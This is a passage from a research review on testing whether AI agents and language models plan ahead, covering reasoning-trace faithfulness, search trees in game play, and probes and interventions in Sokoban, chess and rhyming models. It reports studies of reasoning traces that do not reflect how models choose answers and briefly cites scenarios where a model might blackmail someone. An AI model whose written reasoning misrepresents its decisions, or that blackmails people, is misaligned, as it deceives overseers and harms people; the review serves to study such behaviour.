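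When given no plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still mostly followed the standard order, and its success rate fell only slightly. When the researchers told it to patch the bug before reproducing it, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better. That is possible, but a habit from training explains the behaviour equally well, because Devstral used the same order when it had no plan. It could have reproduced the bug first without comparing the two orders.

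Models often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, which suggests that they were using the plan in some way. However, the largest drops came from DeepSeek-R1, which began to write its tool calls in the wrong format. This happened on 349 bugs when the researchers removed the reproduction step, and on 413 when they only added a request to summarise the changes at the end. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about planning. An evaluator who replaces a plan should also try a harmless change of wording, to check that the agent doesn't fail whenever the prompt is unfamiliar.

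A more informative test would use two replacement plans. One would be as good as the agent's own, such as a plan to repair the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself. The other would contain a hidden dead end, such as deleting at step two a data file that the agent needs at step six and cannot restore.

| Agent | Given the equally good plan | Given the plan with the dead end |
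|---|---|---|
| Follows any plan in its prompt | Adopts it | Deletes the file and fails |
| Follows a trained routine | Ignores it | Ignores it, and may succeed |
| Reacts to feedback | Adopts it | Deletes the file, then discovers the problem |
| Looks ahead | Can adopt it | Changes the plan before deleting the file |

An agent that adopts the good plan and corrects the bad one before step two behaves as a planner should, but it might only be following a rule against deleting files. The evaluator should therefore add a third plan with the same deletion and a step six that doesn't need the file. An agent that looks ahead can delete the file, while one that follows the rule will refuse again. The agent should get one attempt at each plan and see no test results before step two. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with new files and new bugs.

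## Using a written reasoning trace as evidence of search

A model's reasoning trace often reads like a search, in which the model proposes an action, imagines what would follow, then drops the idea and tries another. Such a trace supports the lookahead claim only if it contains a search, with several possible actions and predictions of where they lead, and that search determines what the model does. Careful reading can show whether the trace contains a search, but testing whether the search determines the model's action requires an experiment, because a model could write out a search and still choose its action in some other way.

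*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test for faithfulness. For example, Gemini wrote that it would put every block on the table and rebuild, but this is evidence about its method only if the trace was faithful.

### Turning text into a tree

A long trace full of alternatives can still record a poor search. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes models that take steps the problem doesn't allow, explore states that neither lead to the goal nor rule anything out, or misjudge the state they have reached. The harm from these errors grows exponentially with the complexity of the task, so they may go unnoticed on easy problems.

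*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the searches in reasoning traces from four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The researchers chose it partly because it is probably much rarer in training data than chess or Go. They ran a tournament in which each of 27 models played every other model four times, and they obtained 9,696 complete traces from 14 of the models.

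GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It read each trace and listed every move that the player had explicitly considered, along with the replies. The result was a tree like this one, in which the numbers are the row and column of a square:

```
current board
├── player takes (2,4)
│       ├── opponent takes (1,3)
│       └── opponent takes (2,2)
└── player takes (0,3)
```

This tree has a breadth of two, because the player considered two first moves, and a depth of two plies (a ply is one move by one player). To check the judge, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. The judge's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the human ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of traces and the whole tree in 75%.

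The traces did contain searches, but they were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 plies depending on the model. A model averaging 1.00 almost never wrote down a reply to its own move. Models with larger trees won more games, and the benefit seemed to come from breadth. In a regression that included both measures, breadth predicted a model's win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth did not (p = 0.82). This is only weak evidence that depth is useless, because the regression covered at most 14 models, and those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply.

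### Which rule predicts the move?

To test whether the models used their trees, the researchers compared four rules for predicting each move. All four evaluate a board by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row that a player could still extend to four. The researchers fitted the pattern weights separately for each language model and each rule.

- The full-tree rule evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player makes the move that is best for itself.
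- The myopic rule evaluates only the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with a number γ between 0 and 1 as the weight on the deeper positions.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and evaluates every legal move.

Suppose a trace considers two moves. X looks better at once, but the opponent has a strong reply to it.

| First move | Value at once | Value after the reply |
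|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −10 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |

The myopic rule picks X, because 5 is more than 2. The full-tree rule picks Y, because 2 is more than −10. Under the discount rule, X is worth

(1 − γ) × 5 + γ × (−10) = 5 − 15γ

which drops below Y's value of 2 once γ exceeds 0.2. The rules also allow for some randomness, by making the probability of each move proportional to the exponential of its value. A myopic player would therefore choose X about 95% of the time, and a full-tree player almost never.

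The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the trace, so the first moves listed in a trace helped predict the choice.

Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed either the full-tree rule or the myopic rule, to check that their method could tell the two apart. For 12 of the 13 models, the method identified the right rule whichever one the simulated players followed. A player that follows the myopic rule predicts the immediate result of each move but doesn't compare sequences of actions, so it doesn't meet the definition of decision-time planning.

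### Deleting paragraphs from the trace

A rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chooses them, so the researchers also edited the traces of three models. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph by its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of every move it simulated. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the model its shortened trace, closed the reasoning and asked for a move immediately. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy its answer from them.

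| Deleted in addition to the final decision | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The chosen move's branch, except paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

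The second row shows that the trace affects the choice of move. The last two rows suggest that the trace's deeper parts have little effect on it, because the models nearly always chose the same move when they could see only the shallow paragraphs.

However, a shallow paragraph can contain the result of a deep search. Suppose a model works through several replies and then writes "so (2,4) is safe". That sentence mentions only a first move, so it could remain when the analysis behind it is deleted. The model would then keep its move even if the deep search had originally decided it. A stricter test would also delete such conclusions and use only positions like the X and Y example, where looking deeper should change the choice.

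Deleting text also produces traces that the model would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into a trace had little effect on the blackmail rate, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Edits like those of Chen and colleagues might therefore understate the influence of the deeper paragraphs, although they were sensitive enough to detect that of a whole branch.

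### Other explanations for the myopic result

The myopic rule's evaluation counts the opponent's unfinished rows, so a position in which the opponent is about to win can score badly before the player considers the winning reply. In the example, such an evaluation might immediately give X a value of −10. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games. A good evaluation of the current position can therefore partly replace a deeper search, so a win is weak evidence that the player looked far ahead.

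People seem to rely on shallow search when a game is new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked people to judge how fair unfamiliar board games would be. A simulated player that looked one step ahead, and valued both advancing its own goal and blocking its opponent's, explained 81% of the variation in these judgements, compared with 65% for a version that searched about five steps ahead. The one-step player evaluated about 500 times fewer positions, yet its estimates of the games' outcomes correlated well with the outcomes under perfect play.

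The judge's errors may also have made the full-tree rule fit worse. The judge found 97% of the first moves that the human annotator found, but only 84% of the moves at depth four. One missing or misplaced reply can change the value of a whole branch under the full-tree rule, but it doesn't affect the myopic rule. These errors don't explain why the trees were shallow, because the judge added about as many deep moves as it missed.

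The choice of board patterns made some difference too. When Chen and colleagues refitted the rules with a more general set of patterns, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but γ stayed above zero for three of them, at 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. They describe these weights as small, but a small weight can be enough to make a player reject a disastrous move. In the example, a γ of 0.21 makes Y slightly more likely than X, and a γ of 0.44 makes the player choose Y about 97% of the time.

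GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Only the setting differed, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. That improvement is compatible with myopic choice, because a player that considers more first moves is less likely to overlook a good one.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' shallow trees with a depth of four to six plies in people. That figure comes from a study of the same game, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can observe a person's search directly, so the researchers fitted a search program to people's moves and measured how far ahead the program looked.

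The two depths therefore measure different things. One counts the moves a model wrote down, and the other is the length of the best line in a program that imitates a person. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their estimate is higher than the depth players report. Their program often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and the estimated depth fell when they added a rule for stopping early. A language model may also take a reply into account without writing it down, which would make its written depth too low.

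Human skill also depends on more than search depth. Over five sessions of practice, players improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. These figures fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' statement that human expertise rests primarily on deeper search. The better-supported contrast is that a search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did, while the myopic model better predicted the language models' moves.

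### Faithfulness on other tasks

Whether a model uses its trace seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which both also played in the four-in-a-row tournament. The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its trace, either from its activations or by making it answer immediately. They also used another language model to try to predict the answer from the partial text alone.

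On exam questions that mostly required recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, before the text revealed it. The models had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were undecided. On difficult science questions, the predictions improved gradually over the trace, especially for DeepSeek-R1. A four-in-a-row game also mixes easy and hard decisions. If the deeper parts of a trace matter only in hard positions, averaging over all positions will make those parts look unimportant.

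A model's written reasoning sometimes leads to a different answer from the one the model gives. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B assigned the correct option for a physics question a probability of at least 0.89 throughout its trace, even though its written calculation gave a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58.

Even a trace in the exact format of a search algorithm may not record a search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included traces of A*, an algorithm that repeatedly expands the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance remaining. Because A* has strict rules, a program could check every step. The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid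 trace. Other models, trained on traces swapped between mazes, did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. These results show that a search-like trace can accompany a correct plan without having produced it. They don't show that the traces of large reasoning models, which learn differently, are equally uninformative.

In other cases, the model's choice changes greatly during the trace. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured the probability that a model would choose the best action in a repeated game, before and after its reasoning. The probability rose from 0.34 to 0.94 against an opponent that always defected, but fell from 0.71 to 0.35 against one that copied the model's previous move. A trace that influences the choice can therefore make it worse, so a model's failure is not evidence that it ignored its reasoning.

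### Newer models and hidden traces

The four-in-a-row tournament used models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may make better use of deep search. The closest follow-up, *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), extracted search trees from traces about life-and-death problems in Go, in which a player must save or capture a group of stones. Its models included Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models did not search much deeper when the problems required it. Reference solutions averaged 2.8 moves on the easy problems and 11.9 on the hard ones. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find the first move without a list of options, the average maximum depth of its trees was 4.8 on the easy problems and 4.9 on the hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 4.4%. (These depths appear to include the verdict that closes each branch, so they are not comparable with those from four-in-a-row.)

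Bai and colleagues conclude that the depth and width of search matter less than whether a model spends its effort on the right first move. Their efficiency score tracked accuracy closely, but this is partly due to how the score is defined. The score is higher when a model examines the correct move early and at length, and a model is likely to choose a move it has examined at length. The result also doesn't show whether the replies deeper in a branch affected the choice, so it doesn't replicate Chen and colleagues' main finding.

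Outside researchers can't easily run that test on the leading companies' models because these usually show only summaries of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their 27 models for this reason, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A summary may omit a search or make a disorderly one look systematic. The companies have the full traces and could run the test.

### Rewinding the trace

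An evaluator with a full trace can measure the effect of a step without cutting holes in the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, rewind a trace to a chosen step and let the model continue many times, both with and without that step. The importance of a step a, written after the text s, is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

To measure how a step in a reasoning trace affects the answer, an evaluator can sample continuations from just before and just after the step and compare the share that end in the model's original answer. In one trace about a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second, which identified a misplaced point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such traces could only partly identify the important steps, so an evaluator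 is unlikely to find them all by reading alone.

Du and colleagues found that when a small model used its thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began. But the continuations used to estimate the chance of success include all the reasoning still to come, so a model that searched reliably would also be likely to succeed from the first step. In the same way, someone who can do long division is likely to get the right answer, even though they don't know it when they start.

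For the bug-fixing agent, an evaluator could rewind to just before the model wrote that an edit would break a function's callers, then sample continuations with and without that warning. If the model makes the edit in 60% of the continuations without the warning and 10% of those with it, the written prediction changes the action, as the lookahead claim requires. If the rate is 10% either way, the warning made no difference, and the model may have rejected the edit for some other reason.

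A model doesn't have to search in words, so it could have searched even if its written reasoning shows no search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons by passing its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. On multiple-choice questions, the model spread its probability over several answers, moved towards one, and in 32% of cases abandoned that answer for another, without any of this appearing in text.

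## Looking for a plan inside the network

When a model searches without writing anything down, its activations hold the only record of the search. Researchers can read information from the activations with a probe, or they can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the agent behaves differently. Probes are good at finding something that looks like a plan, but researchers need an intervention to show that the agent acts on it.

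### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the robot's network, while the robot is still in the hall, contains information about where it will go after the cupboard. The researcher records the activations g at many such moments, labels each record with where the robot went later, and trains a weight vector w for each possible answer. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, scores answer k as

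score(k) = w_k · g

and predicts the answer with the highest score. If it predicts well on new runs, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

The robot could still have no plan. The probe might compute the answer from something simpler in the activations, such as the robot's position. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the raw observation, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and compare its accuracy with the first probe's. The future can also be predictable without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. And a network may contain information it never uses. In the grid experiment of Luo and colleagues, the probe often identified the best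 move when the model chose a worse one.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher might add w_k to the activations, which pushes the network towards representing answer k. Another option is to set some activations to zero, as when researchers switched off a feature in Llama during a two-step task. The researcher can also replace activations with those from a different run, which is called activation patching. If the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, the information affects its choices.

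To support the claim that an agent looks ahead, a researcher needs to alter the network's representation of later actions, or of their predicted results, and show that this changes what the agent does now. Altering the representation of the next action isn't enough. Every agent must represent that action somewhere, so the change would redirect a planner and a rule-follower alike.

### A Sokoban agent that does better when it waits

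The best evidence of planning inside a network comes from agents that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the design these agents use, called DRC. A DRC network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board, and it runs several rounds of computation, or ticks, before each move. It learns through model-free training, without being given a transition model or a search procedure.

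The first sign of planning was behavioural. DRC agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions. On some levels it also stopped the agent from pushing its first box onto a target too early.

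A robot that acts on two stored rules would gain nothing from waiting in the hall, so this result is evidence against a simple cached policy. But the layers of a DRC network mostly pass information between neighbouring squares, so the extra ticks might only give information about a distant wall time to spread through the network.

Bush and colleagues looked inside one of these agents. Its network had three layers and ran three ticks per move, and it played on boards of eight by eight squares with four boxes and four targets. Because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on the squares around it, the researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They probed for two concepts:

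- *agent approach direction*, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square; and
- *box push direction*, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and two squares down, the box push directions look like this, with dots for "never":

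```
box →     →     ↓
  ·       ·     ↓
  ·       ·   target
```

The researchers could fill in the labels only after an episode ended, because the labels depend on what the agent went on to do. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The main probes used only the 32 activations at a single square and had 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. These probes did far better than comparison probes that received the board instead of the activations. When drawn on the board, the predicted arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

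Next, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better and better. An agent that looked up a stored answer should have had it from the start, so the gradual improvement suggests that the network builds its plan step by step. However, the match would also improve if the agent were gradually settling on a bad plan, because the arrows are compared only with what the agent later did.

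### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk or for it to push a box along. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained, random probes.

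| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way: trained probe, random probe | Agent pushes the box the long way: trained probe, random probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6%, 33.7% | 56.2%, 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1%, 29.8% | 72.7%, 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8%, 27.8% | 80.6%, 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. But the trained vectors did much better in every comparison. This is strong evidence that the agent's choice of route depends on what the network represents about squares the agent has not reached yet.

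This result is weaker evidence that the agent commits to a whole plan. The researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step, so an agent that merely avoided marked squares one move at a time might also have ended up on the long route. The decoded plans make this less likely, because in the examples Bush and colleagues give, the arrows had changed to follow the long route after four steps.

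The researchers also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies from which the probes could decode the two concepts well also solved more levels when given time to think. One would expect this if the agent used the concepts for planning, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

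The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. In one, the arrows first trace an obvious but blocked route, then change to a longer route that works. In another, the agent switches which box goes to which target.

### From pictures to weights

Bush and colleagues also relied on examples to identify the algorithm. In their pictures, several routes grow from both ends at once, which resembles parallel bidirectional search. Such a search saves work for the same reason that splitting a trip into legs does. But a person looking at selected pictures could mistake a simpler process of filling in arrows for a search.

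*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave a group of AI agents the trained network and the research question but not the answers. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings. The agents recovered 8.33 of these on average but missed the bidirectional search. This is only weak evidence against bidirectional search, since the agents were generally poor at finding deeper explanations.

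Much better evidence comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, who worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a separately trained DRC network. They found that they didn't need probes to read the plan. The network's activations form 96 grids, or channels, and many of these each stand for movement in one direction. A high value at some square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

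1. Weights that respond to the image of the board switch on a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route. The extension weights can carry these values back along the route and erase it, so that an alternative can emerge.
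4. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The extension weights contain part of a transition model, because they encode which square a box reaches after a push. The network learned this even though its training objective did not include learning a transition model.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing the memory that the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing it in the 59 channels they had linked to routes lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%. They also used the account to extend the agent's abilities. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which keeps longer routes stable.

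Changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected it in 53.2% of cases, while using a probe's vectors did so in 20.7%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had put weight on channels that correlated with the plan but didn't cause the behaviour. For box movement the difference was small, at 86.3% for the channels and 82.5% for the probe.

The evidence for the bidirectional account now includes the weights themselves, and the researchers found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained from different random starting points. The account remains incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. The agent also evaluates routes crudely. It loses a little reward for every step it takes, but the values in the channels don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner,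 and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two routes. It does not add up the reward of each plan and pick the best, but it does predict where a push leads and whether something blocks it, which seems enough to meet the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions.

### A forager whose future position is predictable

A similar-sounding result from another model-free agent is much weaker evidence of planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a small part of the landscape at a time. They explored each new landscape in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A simple regression on an agent's activations could estimate its position 50 to 100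 steps into the past or future better than a baseline based on average movement.

This decoding worked only for agents that were also trained to report their current position. Without that training, the researchers could not decode position above chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes. If an agent tracks its position and moves in regular patterns, its activations will often contain enough information to estimate where it will be in 50 steps. The researchers did not alter these activations to see whether the agent would change course, so the decoding doesn't show that the agent had compared any routes. Their description of the behaviour as "planning-like" is fair.

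### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the network can also play alone, giving each legal move a probability in a single pass. During training, the network learned to imitate the results of tree searches. It could therefore play well by using stored responses, as a cached policy does, without any lookahead of its own.

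*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for lookahead on 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice to move the knight to g6.

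The network has a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so the researchers could test each square by activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. Patching the landing square of the third move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer. A move with a probability of 50% would fall to

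1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

The first move's landing square and the altered piece's square should matter anyway. Among the other squares, the most influential reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

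Another experiment weakens the alternative explanation that h4 matters because of a stored pattern, such as "sacrifice the knight when the rook can reach h4". Some of Leela's components follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked information leaving its landing square through the rook components only. Blocking the components that matched the moving piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

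Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two good lines. Interfering with the squares of one line often led the network to pick the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Leela appears to look ahead in some positions and not in others. The puzzles are unusually tactical, so the studies don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game.

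### When the lookahead is right and the move is wrong

Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the full network gave a different one. The paper calls these "forgotten puzzles", and many of them end in checkmate.

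When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, they found that the network's lookahead was still working, with the same patterns and somewhat smaller effects. The errors arose in the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe moves, although about 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

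The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. The researchers ran the kind of tree search that produced the network's training targets, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight. The preference for safety was probably a good general rule that the network applied where it didn't fit.

This makes successes as well as failures harder to interpret. In most positions, the safe move is presumably also the move that lookahead would select, so a correct move doesn't show whether the network chose it for safety or through lookahead. Finding a lookahead mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to attribute a particular success to it. A researcher would have to disable the mechanism on that task and see whether the network still succeeds.

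### Two conditions for planning in language models

A language model has no board to search for arrows, so researchers have looked for signs that it prepares for a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is engaged in "latent planning", meaning planning that it doesn't write down, if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to output that word later.
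- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. It is backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" also helped to produce the word "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

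These conditions are stricter than requiring only that a probe can predict the word. But they don't require the model to consider an alternative or evaluate anything, so a model could meet both without meeting Bush and colleagues' definition of decision-time planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of open models. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

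The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary models that re-express part of a network's computation as a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article "a" or "an". These activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Amplifying random features did not help.

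The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, not through a direct association between the two words. When the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. So the model does prepare for a later word here, but that word is only one step beyond the article, so the result is weak evidence about planning in a thirty-step task.

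### Rhyming without planning the line

Rhyming couplets seem to require more foresight. The second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and a poet would usually choose the words before it to fit that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel.

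The internal evidence suggests that when the models start the second line, they usually represent little about how it will end. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position become active and cause the models to attend to the last word of the first line. The models copy the needed sound forward, then select a word with that sound.

To test this, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the features do cause the rhyme, as forward planning requires. But the words leading up to the rhyme had not adapted. While the intervention continued, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original one. When it stopped, the model ended the altered line with the original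 rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

The Qwen-3 models therefore often succeed at a task that seems to require planning several words ahead, even though they plan ahead very little. The largest ones sometimes plan a short phrase in advance. For example, a feature for "night" may become active before the model writes "in the night".

A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, which Hanna and Ameisen describe, had found more evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" influenced both the final word and the words before it. When the researchers altered the planned word, the model changed the lead-up as well as the ending, which meets both conditions. Two models can therefore write equally good couplets in different ways, and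 a reader could not tell from the poems alone which model had planned the line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for where a model holds the coming rhyme. It focused on the line break after the first line, the last point before the model starts writing the second. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyming word much better from activations at the line break than from those at the start of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline using only word frequencies.

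Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

| Model | Rhyme decodable at the line break? | Effect of patching the last word | Effect of patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Strong in early layers, then drops sharply around layer 30 | Up to 63% switch to the new rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Strong in every layer | Almost none |
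| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Strong in every layer | Almost none |

In Qwen and Llama, the probe found information at the line break, but that information had almost no effect on the rhyme. It may have accumulated there only because the model attends to the previous word. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break. The Qwen result also fits Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which the model retrieves the sound from the first line when needed.

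The 63% for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Gemma plans forward from the line break, but because Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme itself, the experiment doesn't show whether the planned rhyme influences the words in between.

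### Plans that change along the way

A model may change its plan as it writes, so a probe that finds no trace of the ending early in a text doesn't prove that the model had no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* proposes that a model's first plan depends heavily on its general expectations, because a person's prompt is unlike the model's own text. It proposes that the plan then shifts and settles as the model writes more.

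In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote lists of 60 random adult heights. Regressions then used the activations at each comma to predict the number that came eight tokens later. They fitted much better towards the end of the list, where they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

One would expect this if the models settled on a plan, but there are other explanations. The models always output their most likely next token, which can make a long list repetitive and so easier to predict. Each regression also used thousands of activations to fit only 69 lists, although the method penalised complicated fits. And the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the results show that the numbers became predictable, but not that the models had chosen them in advance.

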